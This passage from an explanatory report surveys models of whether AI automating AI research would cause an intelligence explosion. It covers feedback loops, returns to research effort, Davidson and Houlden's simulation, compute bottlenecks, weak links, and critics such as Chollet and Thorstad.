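So far we have assumed that the number of chips is fixed or grows independently of AI progress. But AI could also help to design chips, build factories and earn the money to pay for them, and each of these would add a feedback loop.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two hardware loops in addition to the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and more chip factories. To combine loops, they add the r values, and progress accelerates if the sum is above 1.

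Better software and better chips both let the same budget run more AI researchers. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, so that progress in neither field could accelerate alone. If research effort doubles in both fields, software doubles 0.7 times and chip technology 0.5 times. Together, these gains let research effort double 1.2 times, so the next doubling comes sooner.

Chip production starts closer to the threshold, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. That alone gives an r of 1, and any improvement in robot technology raises it. Scarce raw materials lower r, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. In a March 2025 article they called a rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at roughly 50% with the software loop alone, 75% with chip technology as well and 90% with all three.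 These estimates assume no human bottlenecks, such as regulation. Davidson and his coauthors also warned that the loops could fail together, since all of them would be weak if extra intelligence did little to help research.

The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest, because they require building new hardware. If r were above 1 in chip production, progress would therefore accelerate over years, which may be too slow for an intelligence explosion.

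Improvements also spread between companies. Burtsev shows that a group of AI developers can pass the threshold even if each of them would fall short alone. For example, each unit of improvement at one of two similar companies might lead to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units at the other, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Each company's gains would fade if it were alone, but every unit leads to 1.1 more across the two companies. Measuring r inside a single company would miss the 0.4 units gained at the other.

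Davidson and colleagues, whose simulation reaches a singularity within six years, combine such links in a general model. In what they call the technological feedback loop, research in one sector of the economy can make research in other sectors more productive. In the economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

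Cunningham and colleagues apply the same framework to AI. An example with r for the software loop set at 0.7 shows how much the economic loop can add. Assume that AI capability rises in proportion to both software quality and training compute, and that a 1% rise in capability raises an AI company's income by, say, 0.3%. The company then buys 0.3% more chips, both for training and for running AI researchers. Research effort rises by 1.3%, because the researchers are 1% better and 0.3% more numerous, and software eventually improves by 0.7 × 1.3% = 0.91%. With the 0.3% increase in training compute, capability rises by another 1.21%. This is more than the initial 1%, so progress accelerates.

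Without the extra income, the second rise would have been only 0.7%. In this example, the total exceeds 1 if income rises by more than about 0.18% for each 1% rise in capability.

The income can be a whole economy's or one company's. Cunningham and colleagues think the company version is already operating, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. They add that AI companies still get most of their money from investors, so the strength of this loop depends partly on what investors expect AI to earn later. The loop could drive acceleration even without progress in algorithms, if more training compute alone raised income enough to pay for still more compute. Because this loop includes buying more chips, a total above 1 here does not mean that software could accelerate on a fixed supply of chips.

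### Many weak researchers and one strong one

Ord points out that the derivation of p from the Jones equation strictly describes what he calls an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. A measures how efficiently AI can do human-level research, so raising it adds AI researchers without necessarily making them smarter. He thinks of this as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that helped more.

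The lower bound applies only to AI that can already do everything a human researcher can. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the Jones equation makes researchers interchangeable. If only the total amount of effort matters, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, along with the idea that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

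Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how far it can, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. At 0, research output would depend only on the scarcest task.

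The table uses Tadepalli's formula to show how much research gets done, compared to what the human staff could do alone. The left-hand column gives AI labour as a multiple of human labour.

| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, raising its labour from ten times the human level to a thousand times does little more to speed up research. People still have to do the other half, so research could never exceed 5.9 times its original pace, however many copies of the AI were running. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the parts of a process that don't improve end up limiting the whole.

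Extending AI to more tasks also achieves little if AI labour is scarce. If AI labour equals human labour, research doubles whether AI can do 50% or 99% of the tasks, because the same computing power is spread over more tasks. In Jones's model, a fixed population of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth, and efficiency improvements act like growth in the population of AI researchers.

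Tadepalli proves that self-sustaining acceleration needs both of these numbers to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. σ is the elasticity of substitution. If η is 1, the efficiency returns are r. The condition from the Jones equation is therefore one of two requirements, and the lower of the two numbers determines long-run growth.

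In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but growth can still accelerate without limit if the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks fast enough. To meet this capability requirement with σ at 0.61, that share has to shrink by more than 24% each time cumulative research effort doubles. If σ were 0, it would have to shrink by more than half. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks in the whole economy do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated quickly enough. Tadepalli estimates from recent data that efficiency is more likely than capability to fall short.

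Whether copies can replace talent therefore depends on which tasks the weaker researcher cannot do. In Tadepalli's model, more copies don't help with a task that AI cannot do at all, but they can make up for doing a task badly. Tadepalli admits that the original criticism applies to individual tasks too. A thousand mediocre attempts at choosing a research direction may not add up to one good choice, even though each counts as doing the task. The model also includes only the computing power used to run AI researchers, not what they need for experiments and training.

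Forethought and Tadepalli use the words "efficiency" and "capability" differently. If a new model writes better code at the same cost, Forethought counts that as a capability improvement and Tadepalli counts it as an efficiency improvement. Forethought notes that developers can often exchange one for the other. When training becomes more efficient, a company can train an equally good model more cheaply, or spend the saving on a larger model with new abilities. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, the two improve in a fixed relation to A. If developers could shift their efforts towards whichever was holding back research, it would be less of an obstacle than the model implies.

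AI may also get better at AI research without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research. Computers can check the answers to many problems in algorithm design, which makes it easier to train AI to solve them. The software loop could therefore exceed 1, and algorithms could improve faster and faster, while AI still lacked the data to get much better at most other work.

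## The case for a large but limited burst of progress

Some researchers expect automated AI research to cause a burst of progress much faster than today's but ending well short of infinity. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the basic argument in a March 2025 article for the research organisation Forethought. Five months later, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how big the burst would be. They describe their view as intermediate between doubting that the feedback loop would have much effect and expecting extremely fast progress to continue for a long time.

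### What full automation would change

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can afterwards run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computing power used for one frontier training run could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years.

Chan and colleagues made a similar estimate in 2026 by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. If the estimate is off by a factor of ten, the number could be anywhere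 from 2 million to 200 million.

This assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such models might cost far more. If a model had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Better software would then bring the cost down.

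Eth and Davidson thought AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and that so many extra researchers might cut this to a month or two. To show what could happen next, they imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings are faster still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is below 1 in the first and above 1 in the second.

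Their best guess from past data was an r of 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, which a software-only loop would not have.

A fixed supply of chips also limits experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that AI researchers could design experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute.

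Software could improve a lot even if progress slows over time. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson think this may be roughly as fast as frontier AI now improves from software and hardware combined, but the improvement would start from systems that can already do AI research.

### Retraining

Eth and Davidson don't think months-long training runs would stop the loop, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

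Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining slows acceleration. Suppose software has to double five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to become twice as fast, training also has to take half as long, which uses up a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally greater in an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough, because retraining then raises the number from one to two.

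The note also calculates a much longer delay for a case where full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs still take 100 days and software progress is about ten times faster than today's. In one example, the model reaches infinity after five months without retraining and after 16 months with it. If training runs have already shortened to 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the length of the explosion instead of tripling it. The note concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or developers can greatly improve models without retraining them.

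A limited burst would require training runs to shorten only by a fixed factor. For a tenfold faster cycle, a 100-day run would have to shrink to ten days.

### Simulating the burst

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate software progress after full automation. They assume that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They also assume that its supply of chips stays constant and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review.

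The simulation repeats four steps:

1. Software quality doubles.
2. The clock moves forward by the current doubling time.
3. The doubling time is multiplied by 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), which shortens it if r is above 1 and lengthens it if r is below 1.
4. r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when it has improved enough to help research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months by this measure. If full automation makes progress eight times faster, the first doubling takes 11 days. With their median values for r and λ, the next takes 3% less time.

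Nobody knows the right inputs, so the simulation draws them at random from a range, many times over.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The range for the initial speed-up comes partly from interviews. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies about the same 900-fold increase in labour. They expected a shortage of experimental compute to hold progress back, and guessed that overall AI progress would become 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power, so they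 convert the fivefold average into a tenfold speed-up for software. When the researchers estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems would have found the easiest improvements before full automation.

For r, they start from an estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition software. They raise it to about 4 to include improvements it leaves out, such as smarter models and better scaffolds, then lower it to 1.2 because the supply of chips is fixed and returns get worse over time. These adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the data alone do not establish that progress would accelerate.

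A λ of 0.3 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 23% faster. Davidson and Houlden get the 0.3 by multiplying 0.6, for duplicated work, by 0.5, for the share of progress that comes from thinking rather than experiments. They know of no good evidence for the 0.6.

### How far software can improve

The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimate it in two stages, using the human brain as a halfway mark.

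They assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. Training a human expert for 30 years, or about a billion seconds, therefore takes 10^24 calculations. If the first AI system that can fully automate research takes 10^28 calculations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a human. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this factor at between 100 and 1 million.

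Human learning could probably be far more efficient too. Davidson and Houlden list ways to improve on it and guess how much each would contribute.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from far more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
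| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer than others | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row rests on a rule of thumb that a language model should learn from about 20 pieces of data for each of its adjustable numbers. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one per second. By that rule the brain is severely undertrained, though the rule may not apply to brains.

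The gains multiply to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because it seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. The computing power behind frontier AI, adjusted for better software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat the total as room for 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

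These gains would be far larger than any that researchers have measured. The computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell about 100-fold in three years, and Davidson and Houlden don't know of a much bigger gain over any period. However, that figure measures the drop in computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, while the simulation's limit applies to how much better a model can get with the same computing power. There may be more room for one kind of gain than for the other.

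### Three years of progress in one

In the simulation, the burst probably compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, but probably not more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall rate, from software and computing power together. Software has to produce all of the progress in the burst, so fitting three years into one requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. The last column of the table, which is this report's own calculation, shows the chances if software kept improving at its initial speed, without accelerating, slowing down or reaching a limit.

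| Outcome | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the initial speed never changed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year forecasts are almost the same in both columns. The feedback loop speeds up progress in some runs and fades in others, and over a year these effects roughly cancel out. The forecast of about 60% for three years of progress in one therefore depends mostly on the initial speed-up. The feedback loop matters much more for the shorter, more intense bursts in the last two rows.

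To illustrate three years of progress, Davidson and Houlden point out that AI went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in about three years, and from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3 reasoning model in another three. The burst would start from systems that already match human researchers. They suggest that six years' worth of progress might turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones that think four times as fast.

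They don't expect 30 years of progress in one year without a radically new approach to AI. They give about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025.

When Davidson and Houlden included the time for retraining, their results moved by only a percentage point or two. Letting the speed-up build gradually before full automation did not change their main conclusion either.

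### Guesses from a handful of people

Critics complain that the simulation looks more rigorous than its inputs justify. Its estimate of the initial speed-up relies heavily on the opinions of a few researchers, and its estimate of the limits of software relies on guesses such as "3 to 30 times" for better learning algorithms. One critic asked why the figure should not be 300 or three million.

Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that writing it down lets others follow the reasoning and try their own numbers. The paper describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact results deserve little confidence. Davidson conceded that the uncertainty about the limits of software is much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. When he raised the upper end by a factor of a million, the chance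 of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress hardly changed.

The ten-year forecast is sensitive to this guess because in two-fifths of the runs the limit is less than ten years of progress away, which makes the outcome impossible. The three-year forecast never has that problem, but it depends on the interviews. If the range for the initial speed-up were half as high, from 1 to 16, the 60% in the table's last column would fall to 35%. The simulation is therefore more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for its percentages.

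### Ten times the pace after 17 months

Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a supplement to their paper, starting from today's pace of software progress rather than assuming an initial speed-up. They assume full automation and ignore possible shortages of data and experimental compute. They average estimates from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.39.

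The growth rate of software is then proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each time A doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine so that they can use the formula for a geometric series. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate for training efficiency, the nine together take

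4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

| Doublings completed | Length of the latest one | Months since the start | Growth rate, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 27 days | 16.1 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 16 days | 17.3 | 11 times |
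| Infinitely many | – | 19.0 | no finite value |

The last row is this report's own calculation. If the same series continued forever, it would add up to 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months, so the model reaches infinity only two months after the pace becomes ten times faster. (The earlier comparison of delays put the infinity at 16.7 months because it had progress accelerating during the first doubling, which shortened that doubling to less than 4.5 months.) On any hyperbola, nine-tenths of the time to infinity has passed when the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value. The useful prediction, a tenfold faster pace, therefore falls just before the point where the equation must fail, and it could be wrong if the equation fails even a little early.

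By then, however, software would have improved only about 370-fold. That is less than three factors of ten, and Davidson and Houlden think 6 to 16 are available. Training time is a more immediate problem, because the last few doublings would take a month or less each.

Chan and colleagues also get far more acceleration from r than Davidson and Houlden do, although their values of r, 1.39 and 1.2, are not far apart. Davidson and Houlden's median inputs imply a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.25, so the growth rate rises as A^0.05, compared with A^0.39 for Chan and colleagues. Even if r never fell, the growth rate would take 66 doublings of software to rise tenfold. Davidson and Houlden count two doublings of software for every doubling of training efficiency, so this is 33 doublings on Chan and colleagues' scale, compared with 8.5 in Chan and colleagues' own calculation. Most of the speed in Davidson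 and Houlden's median case comes from the sudden arrival of a huge workforce, while all of it in Chan and colleagues' calculation comes from the feedback loop.

### Why the burst ends

A fixed set of chips can do only so much, however good the software. At that limit, more research achieves nothing and r is zero. So if r is above 1 when AI takes over research, it must fall below 1 before reaching the limit. Chan and colleagues accept this, but say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Eth and Davidson see no good reason why the limit should lie just above the abilities of the first AI systems that can do all the research, since humans are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible.

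In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling, so if r starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the doublings between full automation and the limit. The growth rate peaks at that point, at most about a third above its initial level. Most of the improvement in software comes after that, while progress is slowing down.

The same assumption would weaken Chan and colleagues' result, which holds only if r stays at 1.39. If r instead fell steadily to zero over 11 factors of ten of software improvement, the growth rate would peak at about five times its starting value, by this report's calculation. It would get close to ten times only if software could still improve by about 16 factors of ten. But Davidson and Houlden assumed a steady fall for simplicity. If r stayed high until software was close to its limit, the burst would be much larger.

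People could also end the acceleration sooner. Eth and Davidson suggest that governments and companies might put up barriers when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic. This could keep growth close to exponential.

A shortage of good data would probably slow the burst without changing its shape, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Much of what AI systems know about AI research comes from millions of articles and programs written by people about today's methods. No such material will exist for the new methods AI systems invent, so they will have to produce it themselves. They will also have to create training data better than anything human experts can provide. The article argues that these problems make every step harder by about the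 same amount. If each step takes 50% longer but is still shorter than the one before, progress accelerates anyway. Its author would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

The article concedes that another problem could prevent the explosion altogether. Some algorithms work well only in very large training runs, so part of past software progress may have depended on the growing supply of chips. If software would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute, the estimates of r should be halved. Chan and colleagues' 1.39 would become about 0.7, and progress would slow from the start. Davidson and Houlden's estimate already includes a 44% cut for this reason, which leaves it at 1.2, only slightly above 1.

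## The case that progress stays steady or slows

Most critics of the intelligence explosion accept that AI can help to improve AI, but expect an obstacle such as a shortage of good ideas or chips to hold progress back before it accelerates very far. Some of these obstacles could prevent acceleration altogether, while others would only limit how fast progress becomes, possibly at a pace far above today's.

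### Chollet on self-improving systems

François Chollet's best-known statement of the case is a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes Chollet's own summary. Chollet denies that general intelligence exists, because a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks people's environment now limits their intelligence more than their brains do, and that much of human intelligence is in civilization rather than in individual brains. If so, a machine with a much better brain would gain little until its surroundings improved too.

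*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answers Chollet's essay passage by passage. Chollet mocks the idea that intelligence gives its holders almost supernatural power over their environment. The reply argues that this describes people rather well from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the technology of 2017 would have looked like magic in 1517. The first comparison supports the reply, since chimpanzees and people have different brains. But people in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017, so the second gap came from accumulated knowledge and tools, as Chollet would expect.

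In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet says that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any problem-solving process. But he argues that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part makes another the bottleneck. This is a good reason to look for bottlenecks in AI research. It doesn't establish how far research can speed up before reaching one, or whether AI could then help remove it.

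Five years before the essay, Chollet (2012) tried to quantify the argument in *The Singularity is not coming*. He thought that science had progressed roughly linearly even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially, and he built a small simulation to explain why. It has 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers take turns, each putting 100 points of effort into whichever remaining discoveries bring the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

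Chollet's figures fall more slowly than the exponential decline he describes. An exponential decline would explain why exponentially more scientists make only linear progress. But each researcher would then achieve a fixed fraction of what the last one did, and the third would achieve only 120. The figures are close to a square-root rule, in which four times as many researchers have twice the total impact. Under that rule, if the number of researchers grows exponentially, progress also grows exponentially, at half the rate, until the pool of discoveries runs low. This corresponds to returns to research effort, r, of 0.5.

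Chollet's model of a self-improving AI assumes the steeper decline. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next, but is worth less than the last by a constant factor. If each is worth half as much as the one before, all of them together are worth no more than twice the first, however fast the AI works. The AI stagnates because of this assumption; with an r of 0.5, it would slow down but never stop. Chollet also allows that the AI's progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained.

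### Thorstad on the burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the strong claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons. He thinks that a claim of such sustained growth is extraordinary and so requires extraordinary evidence. He also argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, that physical resources are limited, and that huge gains in hardware have brought much smaller gains in intelligence.

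None of these objections is decisive, since a defender of the intelligence explosion can always assume improvements large enough to outweigh them. But that assumption needs evidence, and Thorstad finds too little in the philosophical arguments.

Bostrom suggests that the intelligence of AI systems has been doubling every 18 months. In his equation, progress equals effort divided by recalcitrance, so constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance halves with each doubling. According to *Summary*, a forum post that outlines Thorstad's paper, Thorstad objects that the 18-month figure does not fit the record. Hardware has improved exponentially, but each improvement has added less and less intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

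Bostrom's inference is also weak because effort was not constant. If effort doubled whenever intelligence did, recalcitrance would have stayed the same. But Thorstad's objection depends on how he measures intelligence. Chess programs have improved linearly in their ratings but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, so recalcitrance can appear to be rising or constant depending on the measure.

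The burden of proof also depends on the claim. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which defends the hypothesis against its recent philosophical critics, defines it more modestly, as a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. A tenfold speed-up that lasts a year or two needs much less evidence than a rise to superintelligence. People who expect steady progress also need evidence, because with a fixed supply of chips, progress stays steady only if r is very close to 1.

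### Whether thought can replace experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage of it could prevent an explosion driven by software alone. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea of such an explosion.

Suppose a company has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a week. If every idea needs an experiment, a thousand researchers will still test only ten ideas a week. Economists would call researchers and chips complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. But perhaps a thousand researchers could rule out most bad ideas by thinking, and design each experiment to answer several questions. Extra researchers could then make up for a shortage of chips, and economists would call the two substitutes.

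The elasticity of substitution measures where a company falls between these cases. The table uses the standard formula to show how fast research would go with more researchers, human or artificial, but the same chips. It assumes that researchers and chips carry equal weight today and leaves out duplicated work.

| Research labour, compared with today | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.89 | Elasticity 2.58 |
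|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 2.0 | 16 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 325 | no limit |

At any elasticity below 1, the supply of chips caps research input. Software progress could then accelerate without limit only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. But if they did, a fixed staff of human researchers could have started an explosion without AI, which is hard to believe. Above 1 there is no cap, and r again determines whether progress accelerates.

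Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company that wants the most research for its money will respond by using more computing power per researcher. The response will be larger if computing power is a good substitute for people, so its size gives the elasticity.

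Whitfill and Wu did the calculation in two ways and got opposite answers. Assuming that research depends on the raw amount of computing power, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they assumed instead that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its best models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that researchers and computing power are almost perfect complements.

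The answers differ because frontier models grew faster than computing power got cheaper. Suppose the price of computing power halves while a frontier training run grows to need four times as much of it. An experiment of that size now costs twice as much. The companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on computing power. Buyers do this when a substitute gets cheaper, which fits if the companies wanted raw computing power. They also do it when a complement gets more expensive, which fits if the companies wanted frontier-sized experiments.

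Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, although the second calculation is supposed to measure how companies adjust it. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

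The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, although its margin of error extends above 1. In the table, the ceiling at 0.89 is 325 times today's pace, so an elasticity slightly below 1 would rule out infinite growth but still allow a large burst.

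The ceilings also depend on how scarce researchers are today. Suppose a company had the same chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than other people. The column for an elasticity of 0.5 would imply that a billion brilliant colleagues could at most double its progress. That is absurd, because the column gives chips half the weight, which is too much for a company so short of researchers. If chips had a weight of a tenth instead, the ceiling would be ten times its current progress. Nobody has good evidence on how close today's companies are to this situation.

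### Better algorithms and small experiments

Eth and Davidson responded to the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms let experiments run on less computing power. Whitfill and Wu explain why this may not help. Suppose a frontier training run takes 10 units of computing power and a company has 100 units for research, enough for ten experiments of that size. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it could run twenty experiments on models as good as its old ones. But it will probably use the gain to train a better frontier model with the same 10 units. If experiments are informative only at the new frontier, each one still takes 10 units, and the company can still run only ten.

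The objection is weak if small experiments reliably predict how large models behave. If an experiment with a thousandth of the frontier computing power is informative enough, the company in the example can run 10,000 experiments instead of ten. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that further research may improve these predictions. But some methods work only at a large scale, so small experiments could mislead researchers about them.

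A fixed thousandfold gain would raise the ceiling without removing it. Whitfill and Wu note that it would leave their condition for an explosion unchanged. In their second model, progress would keep accelerating only if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments, though one large improvement might be enough for a limited burst.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

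### Weak links

Some research tasks may remain too hard for AI. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of research "taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. When every step in a process is necessary, the slow steps limit how much the whole process can speed up. The economist Charles Jones, who devised the equation for the returns to research, emphasises these "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

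Suppose a research project takes ten months, and AI can do half of the work. If AI does its half ten times as fast, the project takes five and a half months. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes five months because people have to do the rest. However good AI gets at its half, research can at most double in speed.

| Share of the work that AI can do | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast | Greatest possible speed-up |
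|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it can use extra processors. Tadepalli's model gave a higher ceiling of 5.9 for AI that can do half of the tasks, because tasks in the model can partly substitute for one another. Without this substitution, the ceiling would also be 2.

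The usual reply is that the share of work AI can do will keep rising. If the part that only people can do halved every year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the ceiling on the overall speedup would double every year. AI would also have to do its own part fast enough to approach that ceiling.

The arithmetic also makes early results a poor guide to later ones. Automating the first half of the work raises the ceiling on the speedup from 1 to 2. Going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100, and automating the last 1% removes it. Research might therefore speed up only modestly while AI takes over most of the work, then speed up enormously when it takes over the rest. The speedup might also stay modest for decades, if the last few tasks resist automation that long. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate, or on how much they would slow progress.

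### Picking the low apples

AI agents can already make some improvements to AI software without human help. Most models treat all improvements alike, whoever finds them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead distinguishes easy improvements from hard ones, comparing them to apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while a person can reach them all.

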